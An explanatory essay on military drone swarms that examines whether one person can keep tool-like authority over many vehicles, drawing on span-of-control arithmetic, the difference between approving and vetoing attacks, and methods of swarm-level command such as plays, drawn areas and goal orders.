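# Drone swarms and the limits of human span of control

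## What a drone swarm is and what tool-like authority means

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that people command as a unit and that use software to divide tasks and adjust to one another. Most are small aircraft, but a swarm can also include boats, submersibles and ground robots. Armed forces want to use swarms to search wide areas and overwhelm air defences, among other things, with one operator directing dozens or hundreds of vehicles at a time. Nobody can steer that many individually, so something other than the operator has to determine where each vehicle goes and, if the vehicles carry weapons, perhaps also what each one hits.

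People disagree about how much authority humans lose when they use drone swarms. Some argue that large numbers of drones leave decisions about force to machines, whether commanders want this or not. Others argue that a person can command the group as a whole and keep authority over what it does. Critics of this second view accept that a person can command the group but say the authority is nominal. All sides use several terms loosely, especially "swarm".

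### Four things that go by the name

Reporters often write "drone swarm" when they mean only that many drones flew at once, as the Modern War Institute at West Point has complained. The phrase covers at least four arrangements that make very different demands on people.

In the simplest arrangement, every drone has its own pilot. When Ukraine's security service attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia in June 2025, it used 117 drones and, according to the President of Ukraine, a corresponding number of operators. Each additional drone in such an attack requires another person. In American civil aviation, federal rules likewise forbid one person to pilot more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, as Audronis and Abramovitz explain in *A New Air Traffic Control*.

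A salvo needs fewer people. The crew loads a destination into each drone and launches it, and each drone flies there independently of the others. The drones that attacked Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 come close to this type. Some reports called them a swarm, but Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* likened them to wind-up toys loaded with explosives because they could not work together. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that a single application can now send commands to many drones at once, so they can look coordinated from the ground even though they exchange no information. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes a salvo under one operator in which the drones can respond automatically to some threats, which puts it somewhere between a salvo and a swarm.

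Light shows use by far the most drones. On 3 February 2026 the Chinese company EHang flew 22,580 drones over Hefei from a single computer, and only about 25 of those loaded for launch failed to lift off, DroneXL (2026) reported. The overall record is 33,615, set over Dujiangyan in May 2026, according to Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously*. Nobody steers any of these aircraft. At an earlier show in Liuyang, each of 15,947 drones followed a programmed flight path, according to TechRadar's *China smashes drone display world record*. For a show in Texas with more than 10,000 drones, designers simulated the animations repeatedly beforehand to make sure the aircraft would keep a safe distance, according to *How a spectacular aerial show by China-US team brought Chinese drone tech* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

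A single command can start a drone show with thousands of aircraft, so number alone cannot be the difficulty. The show is easy to command because its designers made nearly every decision before take-off, for airspace they had cleared and where they expected nobody to attack the drones. Audronis and Abramovitz write that the drones in a conventional show cannot adjust by themselves if danger appears in mid-flight. They develop a rival method and so have an interest in the contrast, but the point follows from how a script works. In a military operation, targets move and some drones fail to arrive, so a person or a machine has to decide during the flight how to respond.

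The fourth arrangement is a group that makes some of those decisions itself, and it is the only one that counts as a swarm below. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, define swarms as multi-robot systems in which the robots coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. They list five typical features: mass, diversity, collaborative behaviour, communication within the group, and autonomy with decentralised control. Mass is the vaguest of these, since some experts accept two robots as a swarm and others want at least forty. Collaboration is a better test. Intel flew 1,218 drones in its show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli doubt that they qualify as a swarm, because drones that merely follow their own paths may have no awareness of the others.

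Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, define a swarm more strictly, as a group that keeps a shared picture of its surroundings and decides jointly, with no leader drone or central controller. By that standard, they had seen no true swarm anywhere, and even a hundred drones under one person's control would not qualify. Their definition warrants some caution because Bates runs a company that licenses software of the kind the article urges the Pentagon to buy. The Modern War Institute, however, counts Israel's strikes on Hamas in May 2021 as the first combat use of a true swarm, though it concedes that little about the event is public.

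The wider definition is better for a question about human authority. Suppose a hundred drones search a town and software divides the streets among them. The software may run on one computer at headquarters or on every drone. Bates and Quick care about the second design because it survives jamming better. In both designs, a person has ordered a search and a program has decided which drone searches where, so the operator's position is much the same.

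### Span of control

Span of control is the number of subordinates, or vehicles, that one person can direct effectively. Armies had a rule of thumb for it long before anyone tried to explain it. The British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote in 1921 that the average person works best when directing three to six others. He wanted groups of three near the top of an organisation and six near the bottom, and added that a group could be larger when each member had less responsibility.

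In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to explain the limit on span of control with arithmetic. His paper, reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937), starts with a supervisor, Tom, who has two subordinates, Dick and Harry. Tom has a direct relationship with each of them. He also deals with them as a pair, which Graicunas counts as two group relationships because Dick behaves differently when Harry is present, and Harry when Dick is. Tom must also bear in mind what Dick and Harry think of each other when he leaves them to work together. Graicunas counts these as two cross relationships, for a total of six that Tom has to manage.

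With *n* subordinates there are *n* direct relationships and *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships. Each subordinate can also appear in 2^(*n*−1) − 1 different groups with one or more of the others, which gives *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1) group relationships. The three terms add up to

*n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1).

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
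| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

A manager who goes from four subordinates to five increases the staff by at most a quarter but more than doubles the number of relationships to supervise. Graicunas concluded that nobody should supervise more than five people directly, and most probably only four.

The conclusion is weaker than it appears from the table. Graicunas assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships. Those are the figures for four subordinates, so he assumed the limit rather than deriving it. His formula also counts every possible relationship, including those that never need the supervisor's attention, and weights them all equally because he saw no way to assign comparable weights. When he counted each pair and each group only once, the total for five subordinates fell from 100 to 41.

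His explicit assumption that the subordinates' work is connected matters more for drones. Where each person does a separate task, cross and group relationships matter much less and the span can be larger. His example was a British divisional commander in the First World War with six direct subordinates. Three of them led infantry brigades of the same type that had no regular dealings with one another, so the commander's load was lighter than one would expect with six subordinates.

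Drones may escape the formula this way. For a hundred subordinates it gives about 6 × 10³¹ relationships, which cannot measure a drone operator's workload. Drones have no opinions of one another and don't need to talk with the commander. Engineers can also separate the drones' tasks. In one arrangement that Audronis and Abramovitz describe, four multicopters each kept to their own quarter of the area below 150 feet, a fixed-wing aircraft circled between 150 and 350 feet, and software checked where the other aircraft were before it sent a drone its next waypoint. Dividing the airspace removed most of what Graicunas called cross relationships. The operator still has a direct relationship with each vehicle, but the number of these relationships grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles. Laboratory researchers later tried to measure how many of them one operator can sustain, a figure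 they call fan-out.

A swarm is a harder case than vehicles kept in separate blocks of airspace, because its vehicles adjust to one another. Software manages these cross relationships for the commander, but they still affect what the group does. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how rules for individual robots produce the behaviour of the whole. An operator may therefore be able to control more vehicles but be less able to predict what they will do.

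### Supervising, approving and vetoing

Engineers call the remaining human job supervisory control. A person sets goals and limits for an automated system, watches it and steps in when necessary, without steering it continuously. An airline pilot works this way for most of a flight, with the autopilot on. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) distinguishes the supervisor, who judges the overall situation and changes the plan, from a person who controls low-level actions such as the movement of motors. It also reports four grades of swarm autonomy from earlier research. In the first, a person makes every decision. In the second, the swarm often relies on human instructions. In the third, it mostly acts alone and informs the person of important events, and in the fourth, it performs the task without any intervention.

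These grades describe a task as a whole. An armed swarm needs a separate scale for the decision to attack, since the same drones might navigate without help but still have to wait for permission to fire. Three arrangements are possible, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

- A person must approve each attack. If the person does nothing, no attack takes place. Military writers say that the human is "in the loop", and the permission itself, for one identified target, is target approval.
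- A person can veto an attack. The system announces or displays what it is about to do, and silence lets the attack go ahead. The human is "on the loop".
- A person does neither. Once the mission has begun, the system attacks whatever fits its instructions, and the human is "out of the loop".

The difference between approval and veto matters more when the operator is busy or the radio link fails. A system that needs approval then holds its fire, while one that allows only a veto shoots unless its designers have programmed it to stop when it loses contact.

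Even when a person approves the target, a good deal is still left to software. In an example from Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, a person decides which target to attack and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the swarm then selects which of its members will carry out the attack, based on factors such as distance and payload. Most people would say the human made the most important decision.

The scale misses decisions made before launch, though. A crew that sends a salvo to preset coordinates neither approves nor vetoes anything after launch, so by the silence test they are out of the loop, even though they chose the target themselves, perhaps after days of study. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli similarly complain that diplomatic debates on autonomous weapons concentrate on the last decision before an attack, although commanders and their staffs settle objectives, targets and restrictions well before it.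 A person's part in the final seconds is a poor measure of authority on its own. The whole arrangement has to be assessed, from the order to the aftermath, and the ordinary standard for that is the authority people have over their tools.

### What makes something a tool

Several writers on artificial intelligence want AI systems to remain tools, so they have tried to define what a tool is. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the result, its likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the action to the user. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route but does not drive the car.

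Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, preferred the word "services". In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that very capable AI can consist of many services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time, rather than a single agent with lasting goals of its own. Some of these services may act in the world, and the bounds keep them manageable.

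Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argued that the danger lies in systems that are at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. He urged governments to prevent such systems and to favour what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of these properties and stays under human control. He also proposed strict legal liability for those who build or run systems that combine all three.

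The three tests give different results for an armed swarm. A swarm fails Karnofsky's test because it acts, but every other guided weapon, such as a torpedo, fails for the same reason, so the test can't distinguish between them. A swarm might pass Drexler's test if its orders confine it to a small area for twenty minutes. It could pass Aguirre's no matter how freely it chooses its targets, because it can do little besides find and strike them. Aguirre's institute opposes such weapons on other grounds. Karnofsky, Drexler and Aguirre were not writing tests for military command, so it would be unfair to hold these results against them.

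Each does, however, point to something that people expect of a tool. Karnofsky's user picks the action and knows its likely consequences when picking it. Drexler's bounds make a system's conduct easier to predict and bring it to an end. Aguirre asks for control while the system runs and for someone who pays if it does harm. Put in terms of weapons, this gives four conditions for tool-like authority:

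1. **Choice.** The person chooses what the system attacks.
2. **Foresight.** The person can foresee what the system will do, at least well enough to know what it might hit.
3. **Interruption.** The person can stop it while stopping still makes a difference.
4. **Answerability.** The person answers for the result.

The list is this reference's own synthesis. No army has adopted it, no treaty contains it, and none of the three authors states it in this form.

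The conditions come in degrees, and one can partly make up for another. Users have a greater need to be able to interrupt a weapon when it acts for longer after release and when they can predict less of what it will do. Gunners cannot stop an artillery shell after firing it, but they lose little because it lands within a minute or so, close to where they aimed it. The users of a drone that circles for an hour in search of a target have a greater need to be able to stop it.

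Answerability depends on the other conditions more than the reverse. A court can hold an officer responsible for anything the law assigns to the officer, including events the officer neither chose nor could have prevented, but this is different from the responsibility of someone who swung a hammer. Answerability also distinguishes a subordinate from a tool. A colonel routinely gives a captain an objective and leaves the method open, and the captain answers for what follows. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that a deployed swarm arguably exercises tactical control over its own members, meaning the detailed local direction that normally falls to officers. The swarm would then have a captain's discretion but could not be put on trial for how it used it.

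### The span-of-control argument

One person can attend to only a few vehicles at once, but armed forces want one person to direct hundreds, in conditions that no script can cover. That person must therefore command at the level of the mission, as Scharre expected in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), and leave all lower-level decisions to software. If those decisions include which people and vehicles the swarm attacks, the operator loses the first condition of tool-like authority simply because there are too many vehicles for one person to direct individually.

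## The view that large numbers force decisions onto the machines

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early case for this view. Scharre (2014), in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, subtitled *The Coming Swarm*, expected swarms to bring greater mass, coordination and speed to the battlefield. He predicted that armed forces that learned to use them well would have "a significant advantage over those who do not." American, Ukrainian and Chinese officers, officials and developers have since said similar things. Few of them set out a complete argument, but their statements fit together as follows:

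1. The side that puts more vehicles into a fight has a large advantage.
2. Trained people are scarce, so an army can't add an operator for every vehicle it adds.
3. One person can attend to only a few vehicles individually.
4. Choices about each vehicle must therefore pass to software.

The conclusion is ambiguous. "Choices about each vehicle" may mean only where it flies, or also what it attacks.

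### The case for each step

Scharre started from the shrinking of American forces. CNAS (2015) reported that between 2001 and 2008, excluding war spending, the US Navy's budget grew by 22 per cent after inflation and the Air Force's by 27 per cent, while the number of ships fell by 10 per cent and the number of aircraft by 20 per cent. Cheap uncrewed vehicles offered a way to increase numbers again. Defenders have even less control over numbers than buyers do, because the attacker decides how many drones to send. Russia sent nearly 1,000 drones at Ukraine in a single day in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $1,200 drone is getting an upgrade*, and several Ukrainian companies are now working on interceptor drones that one operator could control in groups.

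The shortage of people is worst in Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia. In an AFP report published by Malay Mail as *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* (2026), Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, said the technology's main purpose is to save soldiers' lives. American commanders can't spare a soldier for each drone either, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). In the same article, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, asked industry for software that would let troops state the effects and priorities they want instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors." The head of Ark Robotics, whose systems are used in Ukraine, told Resilience Media that Europe lacks the manpower for large drone forces unless it changes how it operates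 them.

Scharre put the number of vehicles that one person can direct individually in single digits, but thought a swarm that takes orders as a single unit could be of "basically limitless" size (Roght, *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, 2017). Serhii Kupriienko, who runs the Ukrainian-American swarm software company Swarmer, told Reuters in 2024 that pilots struggle with more than five drones, and that with ten or twenty "it's virtually impossible for humans to manage them" (carried by Kyiv Post). Richard Drake explains in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* that, under the usual arrangement, every extra vehicle brings another video feed and another series of decisions. The drone maker Malloy Aeronautics makes the same complaint in *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026) and concludes that the model "doesn't scale."

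Some people who hold this view expect or want machines to replace human operators. Andriy Kovalenko, a Ukrainian official who works against disinformation, expects artificial intelligence to gradually take over from people holding remote controls in many operations (Euromaidan Press, 2025). Kupriienko's stated goal is to replace all drone operators, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*. He also says a person can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but that this becomes impossible with a swarm.

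Chinese statements put more weight on what the software can do than on a shortage of soldiers. NDTV reported that in January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a test and said one soldier could control more than 200 drones that divide tasks by algorithm. In remarks that 3DTested reproduced, Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the military university that ran the test, credited "autonomous negotiation" among the drones. The point about manpower comes from an American analyst, Hosford (2026), who infers in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* that more autonomy would let China's armed forces use more drones without more people, and perhaps with fewer.

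Many who make this case sell or finance the software it calls for, which is a reason to treat their figures for human limits as estimates, though officers with nothing to sell describe the shortage of people in much the same way. Demonstrations sometimes prove less than advocates claim. After one operator commanded three strike drones against three targets in Florida, an account in Defense and Munitions said a single soldier could now deliver the combat power of entire formations, but Kupriienko thinks a pilot can manage five drones.

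### Too many vehicles, too little time, jammed links

Advocates of autonomy usually give several reasons for it at once. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, lists the main reasons for Russia and Ukraine in one sentence: to rely less on human operators, get around jamming and decide faster. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, is more careful, treating the mental load on operators and the loss of communications as separate problems.

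If every drone had its own pilot, nobody would have too many vehicles to watch, so any remaining motive for delegating decisions to the machines would be unrelated to span of control.

Jamming is a reason to give drones autonomy, however many are flying. The small first-person-view (FPV) drones that Ukraine uses in great numbers need a radio link because the pilot steers by the picture from the drone's camera. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes defence technology, told Reuters that his organisation was planning for a time when "there will be no connection on the front line." Most FPV units were then hitting their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. The remedy was software that locks onto a target through the camera and flies the last stretch after the link fails, which helps a single drone with a single pilot as much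 as it helps a swarm. Distance is also a reason for autonomy regardless of numbers. The Kyiv Independent names missions beyond radio range as one of the most obvious uses for autonomy, but sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let its long-range drones select their own targets.

Adding staff also does not solve the shortage of time. If an interceptor has a few seconds to turn towards a fast target, its pilot has only those few seconds, however many pilots are on duty. Extra staff may even slow decisions if they have to consult one another.

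The motives call for different remedies. Adding people can relieve an overloaded operator but can't restore a jammed link. A fibre-optic cable resists jamming, though it can break, and it doesn't reduce the workload of an operator watching forty drones. When time is short, people can sometimes make the decision before the drones arrive.

Chinese publicity shows how easily the motives are confused. Engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation claim that one person can control 96 of their drones. They also say the drones can finish a mission with "zero signal" and "entirely on their own without human controls," as Hosford reports. The first claim is about span of control and the second about jamming. While the drones are operating without human controls, that person controls none of them, and 96 is only the number of drones he or she launched.

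### Thirty-one supervisors for 125 drones

The limit on attention applies to one person, and armies have always dealt with it by adding people in layers. Scharre himself drew the comparison in 2017, pointing out that a fire team leader can manage three soldiers but not twenty, so a larger force has to be split into subgroups. Nothing prevents an army from supervising drones in the same way.

Take 125 drones and a span of control of five. Twenty-five operators direct five drones each, five team leaders direct five operators each, and one commander directs the team leaders:

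25 + 5 + 1 = 31.

With *N* drones and a span of *s*, the number of supervisors is (*N* − 1)/(*s* − 1) if every layer is full, and slightly more if some are not. The number of supervisors therefore grows only in proportion to the number of drones. At a span of five, each further hundred drones takes about 25 more supervisors. The total depends heavily on the span, since 125 drones need 64 supervisors at a span of three but only 16 at a span of ten.

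| Arrangement for 125 drones | People directing them | Drones per person |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot per drone, with the same layers of command above the pilots | 156 | 0.8 |
| One pilot per drone, pilots only | 125 | 1 |
| Hierarchy with a span of five | 31 | about 4 |
| One commander | 1 | 125 |

An army can fly 125 drones and still put a person in charge of every five, using a quarter as many people as it would need if each drone had its own pilot. A general who sends them all out under only one commander has chosen that ratio, possibly for good reasons, but the size of the swarm did not require that choice.

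In June 2026 Andy Yakulis, whose company sells drone training to the armed forces, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that the US Marine Corps had certified 32 attack-drone operators so far. That is enough to staff one such hierarchy of 31, at a time when the Pentagon planned to buy more than 340,000 attack drones by January 2028. But purchases overstate the need for people, because an attack drone flies once, while its operator can launch another the next day. By Yakulis's figures, Ukrainian manufacturers aim to build 8 million FPV drones in 2026 and the country has nearly 90,000 operators, or about 89 drones for each operator over the year. The number of people an army needs depends on how many drones it wants in the air at once.

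Supervisors also need less flying skill than pilots. Drake says training an operator for a traditional remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks. For drones that navigate and track targets by themselves, training takes between half an hour and a day, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Learning to judge whether a target is lawful may well take longer than that, but it is a different skill from flying, and an army can teach it to different people.

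The single commander needs more people than the table suggests. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), Kupriienko has said that one operator could potentially control 20 drones or more, but that in practice preparing the aircraft sets the limit, because each one requires a team on the ground. Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) credits his software with cutting the operators needed for a mission from nine to three. But if dozens of soldiers must still arm and launch the 125 drones, removing 30 supervisors reduces total personnel by a much smaller share than the table implies.

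One reply from advocates of delegation is that the hierarchy is expensive. It needs thirty-one people instead of one, and Drake adds that they would need frequent retraining, because drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures. But autonomy costs money too. In Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, Andrii Chulyk, whose company Sine Engineering makes autonomy modules, estimated that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. That is roughly three to four times the price of a $700 FPV drone that a pilot flies at night with some automatic help. Yakulis warns that commanders will hesitate to lose expensive drones, which would defeat the purpose of using them in large numbers. Sine Engineering answers that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions.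 If that is right, autonomy is cheaper on those missions, but the estimate comes from a company that sells autonomy.

Another reply is that drone crews are in danger. Kupriienko told Reuters that pilots work close to the front and that the enemy hunts them. Drake argues that a small team can direct many vehicles from a protected position and gives off fewer radio signals for the enemy to find. The danger is a good reason to have fewer people near the front, but a weaker reason to have fewer people overall, since supervisors can sit far to the rear as long as their links hold. Ark Robotics treats moving pilots to safety and letting each of them run several systems as separate goals.

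The argument about the enemy is harder to answer. Anton Melnyk, co-founder of a fund that invests in Ukrainian defence companies, told AFP that either Ukraine and its partners would achieve this kind of autonomy "or the enemy will." Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has warned that whichever side makes the breakthrough first may gain an insurmountable lead. If one side staffs the full hierarchy of 31 people and its opponent uses one commander for every 125 drones, the opponent could direct 3,875 drones with the same number of people. Few armies would accept that disadvantage for long if the opponent had that many drones and the crews to launch them.

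Competition of this kind puts an army that refuses to delegate at a disadvantage, but this does not show that delegation is unavoidable. If the opponent's advantage comes from drones that fly and coordinate without pilots, an army can match it and still have people choose the targets. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the Ukrainian autonomy company The Fourth Law, compares full autonomy to the race for the atomic bomb and wants machines to take over target selection. Yet he calls swarms "totally overhyped" and wants autonomy for all kinds of drones, so his argument depends little on the number of vehicles per operator.

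### Delegated flight and delegated targeting

Even the hierarchy of 31 depends on a good deal of software. An operator can't steer five aircraft by hand at once, so the aircraft have to hold their courses and keep clear of one another on their own. For all 125 to work as a swarm, software must also divide the tasks among them, because 25 operators could not settle by radio which drone takes which street before the situation changed. The argument from numbers therefore holds for flight, spacing and task allocation, which people who want large swarms have to delegate.

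Choosing targets is a separate job from flying, and one person can often do it for several drones. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, flies heavy bombers against targets 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes each way. Software does nearly all the flying for up to five bombers at a time, and one pilot connects to each in turn for a few minutes to aim its strike. If each strike takes four minutes, the pilot can complete all five in 20 minutes, less time than one bomber takes to reach its target.

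Automating the flying also provides much of the military benefit. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, while people still decide whether to engage. Swarmer's American chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP that the technology could not yet be trusted to decide "what's a valid target" and added, "We want the humans to be in charge." Drake's operator leaves navigation to software and authorises the attacks.

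The Pentagon was less clear in 2026, when it asked industry for swarms that need "minimal operator intervention" but stay under "meaningful human command," and that carry automatic target recognition, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The two phrases are compatible if software handles movement and points out possible targets for a person to approve, but much harder to reconcile if it also chooses what the swarm attacks.

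Kupriienko's example goes further than Fink's statement. Ten drones receive an order to find and strike any tanks or jamming equipment in a given area. He says the person who gives the order remains responsible for making sure there are no civilians there, as with rocket artillery. The number of drones doesn't explain why software should pick the individual targets, since two operators could check all ten drones if each can handle five. A jammed link or a wish to save the operators' time might explain it.

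Large numbers of drones can put pressure on targeting by raising the rate at which targets are found. If a swarm finds *r* possible targets a minute and a person needs *t* minutes to check each one, the job takes about *r* × *t* people. A hundred drones searching mostly empty country might find two targets an hour, which one person could check with time left over. If the same drones met an armoured column and found a hundred vehicles in five minutes, they would be finding twenty a minute, and at thirty seconds per check it would take ten people to keep up.

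Using ten people is feasible. Scharre suggested in 2015 that staff could divide the work on a swarm by function, with one person setting goals, another monitoring the vehicles and a third approving the use of force. An army could enlarge only the group that approves attacks. If just one person is available, the drones can wait for approval one at a time, but the enemy may shoot them down or the column may drive away. Otherwise the commander can let the software choose, or can look at the column once and give a single order to attack it.

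## The view that one person can command a swarm as a whole

In swarm-level command, a person gives an order to the group and software turns it into tasks for individual drones. Defenders of this approach argue that the person controls the swarm, and each drone is only a component of it. They build on cases such as a commander who looks at an armoured column once and orders a swarm to attack it, which is one order about one target however many drones take part. Similarly, a driver who brakes hard in a modern car is still considered to have authority over the braking, even though anti-lock software sets the pressure on each wheel many times a second.

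The view depends on how the number of orders grows with the size of the swarm. A person who directs 125 drones individually has to give 125 orders whenever the whole plan changes. Someone who divides them into five groups gives five orders, and someone who addresses the whole swarm gives one. If the swarm gains a thousand drones, the first person has to give a thousand more orders, while the other two give no more than before. If authority means giving the orders that matter, the commander's authority does not shrink as the swarm grows.

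Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cautiously supported this view in 2020. They wrote that as the number of robots rises, human control can stay effective only if it shifts increasingly "to the swarm as a whole." They argued that interaction between machines may rule out human control in some circumstances, but does not inevitably do so. They found no validated method of human-swarm interaction that worked at large scale and adapted to changing conditions.

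Experiments give operators a further reason to leave low-level actions to the swarm. Hussein and Abbass describe simulated foraging missions in which even simple autonomous swarms did better than swarms whose low-level actions were controlled by a person, though people adapted better to unstructured environments. The results favour leaving movement to software and keeping a person for the unexpected, but they measure how well the task was done, not who had authority over it.

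### Five ways to command a group

*A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) lists four ways for a person to command a swarm: choosing a behaviour, changing a setting, altering the environment and leading the swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli add orders that state a goal. Merging the two lists gives five methods, which differ greatly in how much they leave to software.

An operator can command a swarm by selecting a play, which is a prepared group behaviour such as searching a building. Each vehicle carries a library of plays, and the operator picks one and usually says where to carry it out. Software then handles movement, obstacles and the division of work. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the library to an army's standing procedures, which make people's responses fairly predictable even in unpredictable situations. The method becomes harder to use when a situation calls for a behaviour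 that nobody has programmed. A play can also contain decisions that the operator never makes separately. In one of their examples, robots ordered to search for an object may, once they find it, switch to tracking or even targeting it because the play includes that step.

One way to command a swarm as a whole is to set the area where the vehicles may operate, and often for how long. Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021), in *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, suggest that an operator could "paint" a region on a digital map and leave the swarm to patrol it for hours or days. The drones would decide among themselves which goes where and which returns to recharge. An operator can also draw virtual walls or no-go zones, which the vehicles treat as part of their surroundings.

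When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from military aircraft, someone asked for a flight plan for each drone. The drones set their own paths in flight, so according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, planners had to move from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box." Boxes were already familiar from other missions, since fighter crews sometimes search an assigned area for targets that nobody has located yet. A box limits where the swarm can do harm, but what it attacks there depends on its other instructions.

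One person can command a swarm by piloting a single vehicle, the leader, while the rest keep formation around it. The person sets the group's direction and pace, and software sets the spacing. The leader can be a drone with a better radio or a crewed aircraft. Barca describes an experiment in which all ten participants guided four simulated drones along a course this way. Steering a leader gives close control of movement but occupies the operator continuously. Saffre and colleagues recommend it for short periods, about as long as a drone's battery lasts.

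An operator can change a setting that every vehicle uses, such as the distance it keeps from its neighbours. Saffre and colleagues class this as direct control because the operator intervenes while the swarm is flying. Barca calls it the most indirect method because the result depends on how the vehicles interact with one another and with their surroundings.

An order to a swarm can have odd results, as an example from Saffre and colleagues shows. Two drones hover 100 metres apart and receive an order to keep 50 metres between them. They fly towards each other at up to 10 metres per second and start to brake when they reach the right distance. A drone moving at speed *v* that brakes at rate *a* needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop, so together the two overshoot by *v*²/*a*. If they brake at 10 metres per second squared, they overshoot by 10 metres, and the gap then swings between 40 and 60 metres.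 An operator who wanted gentler flying might halve the acceleration, but the gap would then swing between 30 and 70 metres. A better program would brake earlier, but even with two drones it takes a calculation to see what the operator's choice of a single number will do.

**Stating a goal** leaves the most to software. The person describes an outcome and perhaps some limits, and software works out the steps and divides them among the vehicles. It can do this through an auction, in which each robot bids for the tasks it can do most efficiently, or with a utility function, a formula that scores possible actions by their drawbacks and benefits. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of protecting a ship from fast attack boats. A person decides that the swarm should minimise damage to the ship, and the swarm picks the actions that score best.

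In 2020 some researchers thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order such as "take that hill." Robots could go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them if a programmer had first defined "red thing" and "protective boundary." Other researchers were already working on broader orders, such as telling robots at a fire to secure the perimeter and letting them work out how.

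| Method | The person decides | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting a play | Which prepared behaviour to use, and where | Which vehicle does what, and any change of behaviour written into the play |
| Drawing an area | Where the swarm may operate, and for how long | What each vehicle does inside the area |
| Steering a leader | Direction and pace | Spacing and the movements of the followers |
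| Changing a setting | A value, such as the distance between vehicles | The movements that follow from it |
| Stating a goal | The outcome and its limits | The steps, the roles and what the goal means in practice |

With this method, either a person or software can choose the targets. An operator who calls the play "attack the launcher at this crossroads" has picked the target, while "attack any launcher in this valley" leaves the choice to software. An operator can also delegate the whole search but keep the decision to attack. In CODE, a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the vehicles recommended actions, and a human supervisor approved them, rejected them or told the group to collect more data.

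Saffre and colleagues cite research in which operators performed better when the automation acted unless they vetoed it than when it waited for their approval. An army that judges its swarm operators by performance therefore has a reason to replace approval with a veto, which would allow an attack to proceed unless the operator objected.

How predictably a swarm responds to an order also depends on how the order is shared among the robots. If one robot receives it and assigns every task, the swarm is fairly easy to predict, but the enemy can cripple the swarm by destroying that robot unless another can take over. If all the robots receive the order and each works out its own part, the swarm survives losses well but is harder to predict. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked four such designs against each other, using their own judgement rather than measurements, and found that none was best on all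 four of predictability, human influence, speed and resilience. They thought a shared library of behaviours came closest to being both robust and predictable, as long as the mission stayed within what the library covered.

### One order in DARPA's OFFSET program

The most detailed public account of such a system comes from OFFSET, a DARPA program that held six field exercises with swarms in urban settings. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN built a swarm of small aircraft and ground robots. Three of its members, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), describe how it worked in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and conclude that a single human can. The commander had no direct view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town and the swarm as a three-dimensional model on a table.

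Much of the work took place before the mission, when planners wrote a plan and tested it in a simulator. The plan consisted of nodes, each containing one or more tactics (the team's word for plays). It assigned tactics to roles or groups, so planners did not need to name particular vehicles. Once the crew had set out the vehicles and switched them on, software matched the available ones to the roles.

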